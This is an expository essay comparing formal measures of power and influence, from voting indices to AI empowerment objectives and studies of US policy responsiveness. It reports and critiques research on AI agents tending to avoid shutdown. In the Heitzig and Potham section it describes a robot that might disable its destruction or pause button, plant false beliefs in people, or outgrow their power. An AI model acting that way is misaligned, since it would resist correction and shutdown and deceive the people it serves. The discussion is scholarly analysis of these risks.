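One can take account of goals without choosing a particular one by averaging over many. Alexander Turner and colleagues did this in 2021 for agents in Markov decision processes. Their measure, *attainable-goal power*, is how well an agent could do from its present state, averaged over many goals it might have. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents it, the formula is

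power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

A goal is a reward function R, which gives a number to every state, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. V* is the highest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over which state it starts in. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

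The formula simplifies for a single vote. Suppose the committee's decision takes effect at the next step and lasts for ever, giving a member the same reward u at every step. Then V* − R(s) is γu + γ²u + γ³u + …, which adds up to γu/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the fraction in front, (1 − γ)/γ, leaves u. A member's attainable-goal power is therefore the best expected utility it could get by voting, averaged over its possible goals.

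Let the utilities of passing and failing be independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and let the other members toss coins as before. A bystander with no vote gets 0.5 on average, and so does a member who also tosses a coin. Now suppose the member votes for whichever result it prefers. This raises the chance of that result by half the member's Penrose measure, m. For A, for example, voting in favour raises the chance of passing from 3/8 to 3/4. The benefit is the gap between the two utilities, and two uniform random numbers are 1/3 apart on average. So

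power = 1/2 + (m/2 × 1/3) = 1/2 + m/6

| Member | Penrose measure | Empowerment (bits) | Attainable-goal power | Gain over a powerless member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 0.56 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.542 | 0.042 |
| C | 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.542 | 0.042 |

The gains are in the ratio 3 to 1 to 1, like the Penrose measures. The raw scores misleadingly make A look only 15% more powerful than B, because most of each score is what Barry called luck.

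### The choice of goals

The average gap of 1/3 depends on which goals we consider likely, but it multiplies every member's gain equally. The ratio of 3 to 1 to 1 would therefore be the same for any distribution of goals, as long as all three members have the same distribution and sometimes care about the result. With three or more outcomes, the ratio can depend on the distribution.

If an agent can settle permanently in any of n states, and the states' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the highest reward averages n/(n + 1). An agent in a room with three such states therefore scores 0.75, while an agent that has been shut down has only one state left and scores 0.5. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the options from one state include a copy of the options from another, perhaps with the states relabelled, the first state has at least as much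 power under most ways of assigning the same rewards to states. They concluded that, for most goals, agents would tend to avoid being shut down.

Thorstad objects with a case he calls Dreamland, in which the designers offer the agent a closed network of many harmless states, such as counting sheep, instead of a single shutdown state. With nine such states, Dreamland scores 0.9, which is higher than the room's score. So either most agents would choose to stay in Dreamland forever, or they would see the nine states as much the same. If all nine have the same reward, Dreamland scores only 0.5.

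Thorstad uses his example against the argument that AI agents will seek power, but it is also a problem for the measure. Averaging over goals was supposed to avoid rewarding pointless variety, but it does so only if the distribution of goals already reflects which differences matter. If the distribution gives every state its own independent reward, the measure treats nine ways of counting sheep as nine different futures.

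Thorstad also points out that having power in this sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whether these are to benefit humanity or to drink green tea, rather than having power over others.

### Power as a range of attainable probabilities

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) compares agents' power without first assuming a distribution of goals. He calls a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes a *lottery*, and considers an agent more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. On the committee, A can give the project any chance of passing from 0 to 3/4 by choosing how often to vote in favour, while B can give it any chance from 1/4 to 1/2. A's range contains B's, so A is more powerful. The length of each range is the member's Penrose measure.

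With more outcomes, a range becomes an area or a volume, and "wider" could mean several things. Tarsney defines four notions of "wider", then asks which of two positions an agent with random goals would choose, assuming it maximises expected utility and its goals favour no outcome in advance.

| Notion | The more powerful position offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | Over 50% |
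| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to spare in all directions | 100% |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least 50% |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Over 50% |

On the strictest notion, an agent usually has more power if it survives than if it dies, because death leaves it with only one lottery, and the agent could probably have had nearly the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Relabelling allows comparisons between agents who control different things. For example, someone who chooses whether a bus is red or blue can then have as much power as someone who chooses whether a meeting serves tea or coffee.

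However, a position that offers more options after relabelling isn't always chosen by more agents. Suppose one position gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another offers a choice between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and a more extreme lottery of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 in the second position, it offers everything the first does and more. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will choose the first position, and one with the opposite preference will choose the second, so the extra option doesn't lead more agents to choose the second position.

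Some pairs of positions can't be ranked even with relabelling. Tarsney proves this with a pair that we can illustrate using two officials in different towns. Each town will put a landfill at one of four sites. Dora can strike any one site off her town's list, and the council then picks at random from the other three. Ed can raise the chance of any one site to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. The table shows the best expected utility each official could get with different goals.

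| Goal | Dora | Ed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the landfill away from one particular site | 1 | 5/6 |
| Bring the landfill to one particular site | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Random utilities, uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Dora's position is better for an agent that would be satisfied with most outcomes and only wants to avoid the worst, while Ed's is better for an agent that would accept only one outcome. No general ranking of positions can predict which one an agent would prefer without some information about its goals. Attainable-goal power rates the two positions equally, but this tie comes from assuming uniform utilities and hides the fact that the two powers are useful for different things.

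People who mostly want to prevent catastrophes need a power like Dora's, whereas a developer or an AI system with one very specific aim needs a power like Ed's. One side could gain a lot of one kind of power while the other side kept most of the second kind. Which side had more power would then depend on the goals used to compare them.

The difficulty disappears at the extreme, because no agent could have more power than someone who could bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney calls this absolute power. An agent can have it without reducing anyone else's power. In his example, a group of friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, power becomes at least partly zero-sum.

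### Measuring human power

Attainable-goal power describes what a perfect planner could achieve, but people make mistakes. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that allows for those mistakes. Heitzig and Potham designed it as an objective for AI systems, which would try to increase people's power without guessing what anyone wants.

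In their set-up, a robot has a model of the world and a list of possible goals, each of which is to reach one of a certain set of states. For each goal g, it estimates V(g), the probability that a person would reach the goal if she pursued it. The estimate allows for her habits, her errors and her beliefs about what other people will do. It also assumes that, when planning, she expects the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out, which gives the robot a reason to make binding promises. Her power, in bits, is then

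W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals. Someone who can choose between k goals and be sure of reaching any of them has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 so that reliable control counts for more. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, which together could lead to four different outcomes, is worth log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

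The measure can be negative, so zero no longer means that an agent has no influence. On the committee, with passing and failing as the two goals and ζ = 2, A can get a pass with probability 3/4 and a failure with certainty, so its power is log₂(9/16 + 1), or 0.64 bits. B and C each have −0.30 bits, and a powerless bystander has −0.91. The order is the same as before.

Allowing for mistakes makes a large difference when there are many options. Suppose a person faces a menu of k options, each of which fulfils a different goal, and she picks the one she wants with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). The number β measures how rational she is, as in maximum entropy goal-directedness. Her power is then the logarithm of k × [e^β/(e^β + k − 1)]^ζ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best size of menu:

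k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six options, which give her 1.09 bits. Two options would give her 0.63 bits, and fifty would give her −0.22, because she would usually pick the wrong one. Her empowerment would keep rising with the number of options and reach 5.64 bits at fifty.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to justify the formula by deriving it from axioms. For example, adding a goal that nobody could reach shouldn't change a person's power, and her power in two unconnected parts of life should add up. They prove that under seven such conditions, the formula must be the logarithm of a sum of powers, with an exponent greater than 1. They also prove that, in a simple one-step choice, a perfectly rational person's score with ζ = 1 is at least as high as her empowerment. The axioms don't determine which goals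 to include or how to calculate the chance of reaching a single goal. For the latter, Heitzig and Potham say that they chose the simplest workable formula.

### Adding up power across people

A robot that simply added up everyone's bits might concentrate power in a few hands. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham therefore combine the scores like this:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

The sum runs over all people, W is each person's power, and ξ (xi) sets how much inequality matters. Each person contributes a penalty that shrinks as she gains power, so giving power to a weak person does more good than giving it to a strong one.

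Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. Each has a penalty of ½, for a total of 1. If one of them loses her last choice and drops to 0 bits, her penalty alone becomes 1, and the total stays above 1 however powerful the other becomes. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 partly for this reason.

This protection can fail when enough other people gain. With three people at 1 bit each, the penalties add up to 1.5. If one loses her last choice while the other two go from two options each to five, the total falls to 1.4, and the robot would count this as an improvement. The 2026 paper gives a general rule: gains to k others who start with 1 bit each can't make up for the loss of someone's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to a billion others would require a ξ of about 30, which would make P depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

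The formula would also be an odd way to track humanity's power over time. One person with 1 bit gives P = 1, but two people with 1 bit each give P = 0, so the total falls when someone with ordinary power or less is born. Heitzig and Potham mention that applying the formula on a very large scale may raise problems of population ethics. It is better suited to comparing what the same group of people could do in different circumstances.

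### What a robot would do with the measure

The 2025 paper reports one learning experiment. A simulated person in a small grid wanted to reach a certain square, but a locked door she couldn't open blocked her way. A robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that a robot can learn to help someone without knowing her goal. But because the grid had only one person in it, the experiment couldn't test the rules for sharing power between people. Heitzig and Potham leave further experiments to later work.

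The rest of their evidence comes from analysing simple situations. For example, if a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and is fairly patient, the robot would do best to act only after she has confirmed a command once. It would also tend to divide resources equally and to follow social norms that help people reach their goals.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of the robot's other behaviour is less reassuring. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that made them cooperate better. It might also gain more power than the people it was helping, for instance by doing research that only it could understand.

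Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the robot measures it. This offers little reassurance if we doubt the measure. The robot calculates people's power using its own model of how they behave, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model. They propose that the robot shouldn't always choose the action with the highest score, in case the measure omits something important, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

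The measure also counts what people can do with the robot's help. Someone who could reach a thousand goals with its cooperation, and two without it, has almost 10 bits of power as long as the robot is expected to cooperate, and 1 bit if it stops. Her position is much like that of the slave with a kindly master. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or reducing people's power. It would then have a reason to leave people with abilities that don't depend on it.

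## Turning separate measures into shares of influence

Each of these measures gives an agent a score, but a claim that one agent has most of the influence over something is about a share. The obvious way to get shares is to divide each agent's score by the total for all the agents. For the committee of three, the results are:

| Measure | A | B | C | Total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes held | 50 | 49 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
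| Penrose measure (giving the Banzhaf share) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 60% |
| Gain in attainable-goal power | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.208 | 60% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 67% |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 85% |

A's 50% of the votes is a share of resources and does not reflect the rule that a project needs 51 votes. The Penrose measure and the gain in attainable-goal power both reflect that rule. They give the same share because, when only two results are possible, a member's average gain is proportional to its chance of being decisive.

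The Shapley–Shubik index gives A a higher share because it fits members whose opinions tend to move together. The disagreements that give B and C their influence are then rarer, which reduces their influence by a third but A's by only a ninth. Empowerment gives A the highest share because measuring in bits magnifies A's advantage.

### What dividing by a total assumes

A's Banzhaf share is 60% because A casts six of the ten decisive votes across the eight ways the committee can vote. This isn't A's chance of getting its way or the portion of each decision that A determines. In three of the eight cases two members are decisive at once, and in one case nobody is.

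Dividing by a total also makes sense only if a score of zero means no influence. On the raw version of attainable-goal power, A scores 0.625 and the others 0.542 each, which would give A a share of 37%. But a bystander with no vote scores 0.5, so adding a hundred bystanders to the list would cut A's share to about 1%, even though the committee hadn't changed. Scores on Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power can be negative. A scores 0.64 bits and the others −0.30 each, so the total is only about 0.04 and A's "share" is more than 1,400%.

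Shares also don't show changes in the total. Suppose head office tosses a coin after each committee meeting and, if it lands heads, ignores the committee and makes its own decision. Each member now has half as much influence over the final result, but A's share among the three is still 60%. So it is best to report the total alongside the shares, or to add head office to the list.

### Merging and splitting agents

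Suppose B and C agree always to vote together, or A breaks up into two independent voters with 25 votes each. The total number of votes and the 51 needed to pass a project stay the same, but the Banzhaf shares change:

| Voters | Winning coalitions | Banzhaf shares |
|---|---|---|
| A (50), B (49), C (1) | A+B, A+C, A+B+C | A 60%, B 20%, C 20% |
| A (50), BC (50) | A+BC | A 50%, BC 50% |
| A1 (25), A2 (25), B (49), C (1) | A1+B, A2+B, A1+A2+B, A1+A2+C, A1+B+C, A2+B+C, A1+A2+B+C | A1 25%, A2 25%, B 42%, C 8% |

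When B and C merge, their joint share rises from 40% to 50% because A's Penrose measure, its chance of being decisive, falls from 3/4 to 1/2. A can no longer pass a project by winning over just one of them. The merged voter's measure is 1/2, the same as B's and C's measures of 1/4 added together. If we used empowerment instead, the same merger would raise their joint share from about 15% to 50%.

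Splitting A more than doubles B's share. B is decisive in five of the seven winning coalitions, all except A1+A2+C and the coalition of all four. A1 and A2 are each decisive in three and C in one, so B has 5 of the 12 decisive votes, or 42%. The two halves of A together have the same Penrose measure that A had, but B can now pass a project with either half and decides when they disagree. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same shares for the four voters, so on that index A's halves together have 50%, down from the 67% A had before the split.

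This assumes that A1 and A2 are independent. If they were two copies of a program that always voted alike, they would still act as a single voter with 50 votes, and B's share would still be 20%. An analyst who counted the copies as independent agents would report a large shift of influence to B that had not happened. It therefore seems better to find out how the agents' choices depend on one another before counting the agents.

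### When nobody is decisive

The Penrose measure averages over possible votes, but we often want to know who brought about something that has already happened. If a candidate wins 11–0, nobody's vote was decisive, because the candidate would still have won had any one voter switched. Yet the voters obviously had something to do with the result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by asking how close each agent was to being decisive. An agent's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

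1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that agent's choice. If no set of changes would do so, the degree is 0.

In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of 1, and the other five have 0. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, so they aren't shares, which would add up to 1. If all three committee members vote for a project, A has a degree of 1, while B and C have 1/2 each, because each would become decisive if the other switched. Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure captures, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

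The scores can depend on which variables we include in the causal model. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If the model includes only the two throws and the state of the bottle, Suzy and Billy each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hits the bottle, Billy's degree drops to 0. Suzy's is then 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we allow a case in which Billy throws and misses, even though his aim is perfect in the example.

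Billy's zero is reasonable if we want to know who broke the bottle, but it would be a badly misleading guide to the future, because Billy could have broken any bottle that Suzy left alone.

Chockler and Halpern also define an agent's *degree of blame* as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The definition can also use the beliefs an agent ought to have had. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing its side effects has no blame relative to her actual beliefs, but may have a great deal relative to the beliefs she ought to have had if the risk was well documented. Forecasters also don't know whose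 choices will matter, so they could use their own probabilities to calculate each agent's expected degree of responsibility.

### Dividing the credit

The method behind the Shapley–Shubik index gives scores that do add up. An agent's *Shapley value* is the change in the outcome when the agent joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could join.

For Dahl's student, either the threat or the promised car was enough on its own. Whichever comes first adds 98 percentage points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 49 points. The two neighbours lifting the piano each get half the credit. If we treat voters who haven't yet joined as voting for the other candidate, each voter gets 1/11 in the 11–0 election, and each person who voted for the winner gets 1/6 in the 6–5 election.

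Shapley values solve the arithmetic problem, but calculating them exactly for k agents generally requires knowing what would happen under all 2^k combinations of agents. That is eight combinations for the committee and more than a billion for thirty agents. We also have to decide what each agent would be doing if it hadn't joined, and the earlier problem of merging and splitting remains.

A Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of any single intervention. The threat gets 49 percentage points of credit, but if Dahl withdrew it, the student would still want the car and would be just as likely to read the book. So the Shapley value is more useful for dividing a bill than for deciding whose behaviour to change.

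### Influence that only groups have

In the student's case, it is easy to see which two people to consider together. In a crowd it is much harder. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, study how people and robots get in one another's way. In their simulations, agents move around a grid. Each can stay still or move one to four squares in any of four directions, which gives it 17 possible actions. A group's influence on another agent is

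(n₀ − n₁) / n₀

where n₁ is the number of safe actions that agent actually has, and n₀ is the number it would have if everyone in the group had stayed still.

Suppose a cyclist approaches a three-lane road where a van blocks the left and middle lanes and a taxi also blocks the middle one, leaving only the right lane free. Without the van, two lanes would be free, so the van's influence is 1/2. Without the taxi, there would still be only one, so the taxi's influence is zero. Without either vehicle, there would be three, so their combined influence is 2/3. George and colleagues would say that the van has *solo influence* and the taxi has *mediated influence*. Removing the taxi makes a difference only if the van is removed too, though the taxi doesn't act through the van.

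If the van and the taxi had both blocked only the middle lane, neither would have had any influence individually, but together they would have had an influence of 1/3. This is *coupled influence*. A study that changed one agent at a time would not detect that the two vehicles were blocking the cyclist.

In one of George and colleagues' simulations, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. The researchers found that the robot restricted three of the pedestrians when they considered agents individually, and all seven when they also considered groups. They rank agents in tiers rather than dividing the influence into shares. Solo and coupled influences go at the top, and influences that depend on higher tiers go below them. Here, their ranking was nearly the same as the one from Shapley values, with correlations of 0.93 or more. Their method can also avoid checking every combination of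 agents. For some pedestrians, the ranking based on individuals agreed much less well with Shapley values, with correlations as low as 0.22.

They also ran 750 randomised cases with eight agents each. Group effects were strongest when the agents were close together and crossed the grid aggressively. Unlike drivers and companies, though, the agents in these simulations don't learn or react to one another. Staying still is a reasonable baseline for pedestrians but would be odd for cars on a motorway, where stopping could block more of the road than driving on. An analyst comparing firms or governments would need to justify a baseline for each one.

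### Whether influence is zero-sum

One agent's share of influence can't rise unless another's falls, but this is true of shares of anything and doesn't show that influence itself is limited. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos examines whether attainable-goal power is limited, calculating each player's power as if the other players kept their current strategies.

Suppose Ruth and Tom play rock, paper, scissors, and each gets 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Their rewards always add up to 1, which makes this a *constant-sum game*. Their power doesn't always add up to 1:

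| Ruth's strategy | Tom's strategy | Ruth's power | Tom's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random | Always rock | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Random | Random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When Ruth and Tom both always play rock, either could win every time by switching to paper. If Ruth starts to play at random, she gains no power, but Tom loses half of his because he can no longer exploit her habit.

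Stavrianos proves that in any constant-sum game, the players' total power is at least as large as their fixed total reward. A player's best reply to the others earns at least as much as the player's actual strategy, so each player's power is at least their expected reward. Summing over all players gives the result. The two totals are equal only if every player is already making a best reply, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*.

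A commenter objected that this is obvious, because when one player of such a game improves, the others must be less likely to get what they want. Alexander Turner, who mentored the project, replied that he had expected total power to be constant in these games however well people played. The table shows why his expectation was wrong.

Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. This follows for players with completely opposed interests, provided that getting smarter moves them towards equilibrium. It is much less clear for agents that share some goals, such as rival countries that both want to avoid nuclear war. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* places constant-sum games at one end of a scale and games in which everyone gets the same reward at the other.

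Players who share a goal can all have more power at once, but they still have to coordinate. Stavrianos suspects that in games with identical rewards, each player has as much power as if everyone else were following that player's wishes. This isn't true for every way the players might behave. Suppose two friends want only to meet, and each chooses between two cafés by tossing a coin. Neither can raise the chance of meeting above 1/2 by acting alone, although they could be certain of meeting if they agreed on a café.

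Adding up power also requires rewards that are comparable between players. If Ruth counted a win as 2 instead of 1 and a draw as 1 instead of 1/2, her choices would stay the same but her power would double. In rock, paper, scissors, it is natural to value both players' wins equally, but we have no such obvious rule for comparing a government's goals with a company's.

### Whose preferences outcomes follow

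A different approach starts with the outcomes and asks whose preferences they reflect. Economists sometimes do this for households. In a simple model, a couple acts as if it were maximising

w × (her utility) + (1 − w) × (his utility)

where w is her *bargaining weight*. Suppose they have £1,000 a month, she spends x of it on herself and he spends the rest on himself, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of what they spend. The best choice of x satisfies

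w/x = (1 − w)/(1,000 − x)

so x = 1,000w. If she spends £300 on herself, her weight is 0.3. The weights add up to 1 by design, and nobody has to listen to the couple's arguments about money.

However, the calculation assumes that we know what each of them wants. If they spend the whole £1,000 on a holiday they both love, any weight fits. The weight also doesn't explain why the couple spends its money as it does. She may have a weight of 0.5 because she can insist on it, or because her husband is generous and could stop at any time, like the kindly master. We could learn more by changing something that affects her bargaining position. For example, if child benefit started going to her account instead of his and she then spent more on herself, her weight probably depended partly on who received the money.

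### The preferences of affluent Americans

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page applied a similar idea to the United States in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed change in policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They then estimated how well three things predicted the result: support among people in the middle of the income distribution, support among people at the 90th percentile, and the positions of interest groups. Bashir (2015) reprints their main coefficients:

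| Predictor | Coefficient considered alone | Coefficient considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The preferences of average citizens seem to matter when considered alone, but they add almost nothing once the model includes the other two predictors. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", and journalists reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

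We could divide by the total again and give average citizens 2% of the influence, elites 56% and interest groups 41%. But the coefficients for people and for interest groups are in different units, and Bashir notes that the model explains less than 10% of the variation in outcomes. The percentages would be shares of that small part. Bashir also points out that the model correctly predicts almost as many policy changes when the coefficients of 0.03 and 0.76 are swapped.

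The "economic elites" also aren't especially rich. Enns (2026) observes in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that the 90th percentile of family income in 2022 was just over $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but their surveys couldn't test this. If they were right, the model attributes influence to people like these teachers that actually belongs to much richer people it leaves out.

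The number of agents also matters. Gilens and Page found a much larger coefficient for business groups than for mass-membership groups, such as unions. But after they adjusted for the number of groups of each kind, the two had roughly equal influence. According to Bashir, business groups were more numerous partly because Gilens and Page had added some to their original list.

### Could the near-zero figure be a mistake?

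Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. The raw correlation between their preferences is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey errors. Bashir suspected this overlap made it too hard to separate the two groups' effects on policy, so he simulated a world in which the true coefficient for average citizens was about 0.4. Gilens and Page's method still put the coefficient near zero in more than 20% of trials.

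Gilens replied that correlated predictors make estimates less precise but don't bias them, and that the estimates were precise enough, with a standard error of 0.08. He also found that Bashir had kept only about 5% of the simulated datasets, those in which each predictor's separate relationship with policy looked like the real one. This left an unusual set in which average citizens' preferences had little effect. Bashir had also converted the simulated results into yes-or-no outcomes, which shrank the coefficients. Without these two steps, fewer than 1% of the estimates were near zero. Gilens's reply seems to answer the simulation, although it can't show that the model includes everything that matters.

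Bashir also points out that middle-income and affluent Americans were on opposite sides of 185 questions, and the middle-income group got the result it wanted on 47% of them. The conference draft of *When do the rich win* similarly found that the rich won more often than the middle, but not significantly more often. It traced most of the inequality it found to policies that the middle and the rich blocked.

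These win rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that affluent people nearly always prevail. But they don't measure influence, because a group can win by luck. Only 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes happened, so someone who opposed every change would have won 67% of the time without influencing anything. When the groups disagreed, the middle-income group was also more likely to prefer the status quo. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a reply to an earlier article by Enns, Gilens also distinguishes a group's influence over policy from the match between policy and the group's preferences.

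### When combining the data hides a relationship

Enns's 2026 article has a different target. In earlier work, Gilens had tried to separate rich from poor by looking only at policies on which their levels of support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this produces *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship that exists within each of two groups disappears or reverses when someone combines them. These made-up figures show how it works:

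| Type of policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| More popular with the affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| More popular with the affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| More popular with the poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| More popular with the poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Within each type of policy, 20 more points of support among the poor goes with a 10-point higher chance of adoption. But if we combine all four rows, the average chance is 35% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour, so their support seems irrelevant. Support among the affluent still predicts the outcome, with average chances of 25%, 35% and 45%.

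Still, the paradox doesn't prove that the poor have influence. The figures fit exactly if a policy's chance of adoption is 10 points plus half the level of support among the affluent, which would mean the poor have no influence. They also fit exactly if the chance is a quarter of each group's support, plus 15 points for policies more popular with the affluent and 5 points for the others. In that case, rich and poor count equally, and the government prefers the policies more popular with the affluent for some other reason. Foreign aid might be a real example, since Bashir notes that middle-income Americans often oppose it much more than the affluent do, while governments use it often because it is a valuable foreign policy tool.

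As with Mr Jones's diary, the records alone can't show which explanation is right. *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026) quotes Enns as believing that his research overturns Gilens and Page's conclusion. But in his article he accepts that Gilens's data can't settle whether policy responds more to some income groups than to others. He finds that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups.

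Elkjær and Klitgaard, in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. Together, the estimates suggest that political outcomes reflect the preferences of the rich better than those of other people, but the results vary considerably between studies and statistical models. This is some evidence that affluent people's preferences carry more weight, but it is not enough to calculate anyone's percentage share of influence. That would require knowing how policy would change if one group's preferences changed and everything else stayed the same.

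## Influence over the distant future

Gilens and Page checked whether each proposed policy change happened within four years. The claim that AI agents may control the future concerns centuries or longer, and over that time an agent can change a great deal without controlling any of the changes.

### Changing and steering

Suppose a landing light has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and is on whenever the two are in different positions. Ann is downstairs and can't see the light or the other switch. Logicians call this rule XOR, short for "exclusive or":

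outcome = action XOR random bit

| Upstairs switch | Ann sets hers up | Ann sets hers down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Light off | Light on |
| Down | Light on | Light off |

Flipping Ann's switch always changes whether the light is on, wherever the upstairs switch is. But if the upstairs switch is equally likely to be up or down, the light has a 50% chance of being on whatever she does, so her influence is 0 percentage points and her switch carries 0 bits about the light. If someone tells her where the upstairs switch is, she can have the light on or off as she likes, and her choice then carries 1 bit, even though the wiring is the same. If she knows only that the upstairs switch is down nine times in ten, she can shift the chance of light by 80 percentage points, and her switch carries at most 0.53 bits.

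An extra vote in favour can't defeat a project, so the voting measures work without distinguishing between changing an outcome and steering it. A voter's chance of being decisive therefore equals the difference their vote makes to the probability of passing. For the landing light, the chance of being decisive is 1, but the difference it makes to the probability of the outcome is 0.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a general limit that this example just reaches. They measure control by how far a controller reduces the entropy of a system:

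reduction with observation ≤ best reduction without observation + information observed

Their example is a controller that can either flip a bit or leave it alone. It can remove all of the uncertainty if it can read the bit, but none otherwise. They add that a controller wouldn't need the information if one of its actions led to the same result from every starting point. Ann could ignore the upstairs switch if an electrician gave her a button that bypassed it.

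The amount of control an agent gains from one observed bit varies, and it can be much more than one bit. dr s (2023) concludes in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* that there is no upper limit. For example, suppose a radio operator wants to send a 1,000-bit message to someone listening on one of two frequencies. If she guesses, the message gets through half the time, so learning the frequency is worth about 500 bits on average. This is compatible with Touchette and Lloyd's limit only if we compare her with an operator in the most favourable conditions, where there was never more than one frequency to choose from.

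### Chaos and cluelessness

Physicists often illustrate chaos by repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). When r is 4, a small gap between two starting points doubles at each step on average. A nudge of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range after about 20 steps, and a nudge of one trillionth after about 40. Whoever gives the nudge will change where the system ends up, but can't predict the direction of the change without knowing the starting point to the same precision. Touchette and Lloyd conclude that a controller who can't see the state of such a system merely perturbs it.

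Chaotic systems can still be controlled. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke proposed waiting until the system wanders close to the target and then adjusting r slightly, in proportion to the remaining distance. If none of the available adjustments changes the doubling, the controller needs at least one new bit of information per step to keep its uncertainty from growing. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies similar ideas to turbulent flow along a wall, where sensors and actuators reduce the drag. In both cases, something has to keep measuring the system and correcting it. A person who wants to influence events 300 years from now won't be there to do that, so she has to either predict the effects of her actions unusually well or leave behind something that will make the corrections.

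*Cluelessness* is philosophers' term for not knowing whether an action's distant effects are good or bad overall. A driver who stops to let a stranger cross may change which children the stranger later has, and therefore all their descendants. The driver has changed the distant future enormously, but stopping seems as likely to make it better as worse. Hilary Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it harmless, because the possibilities cancel out when we average over them. The driver is in the same position as Ann when the upstairs switch is equally likely to be up or down.

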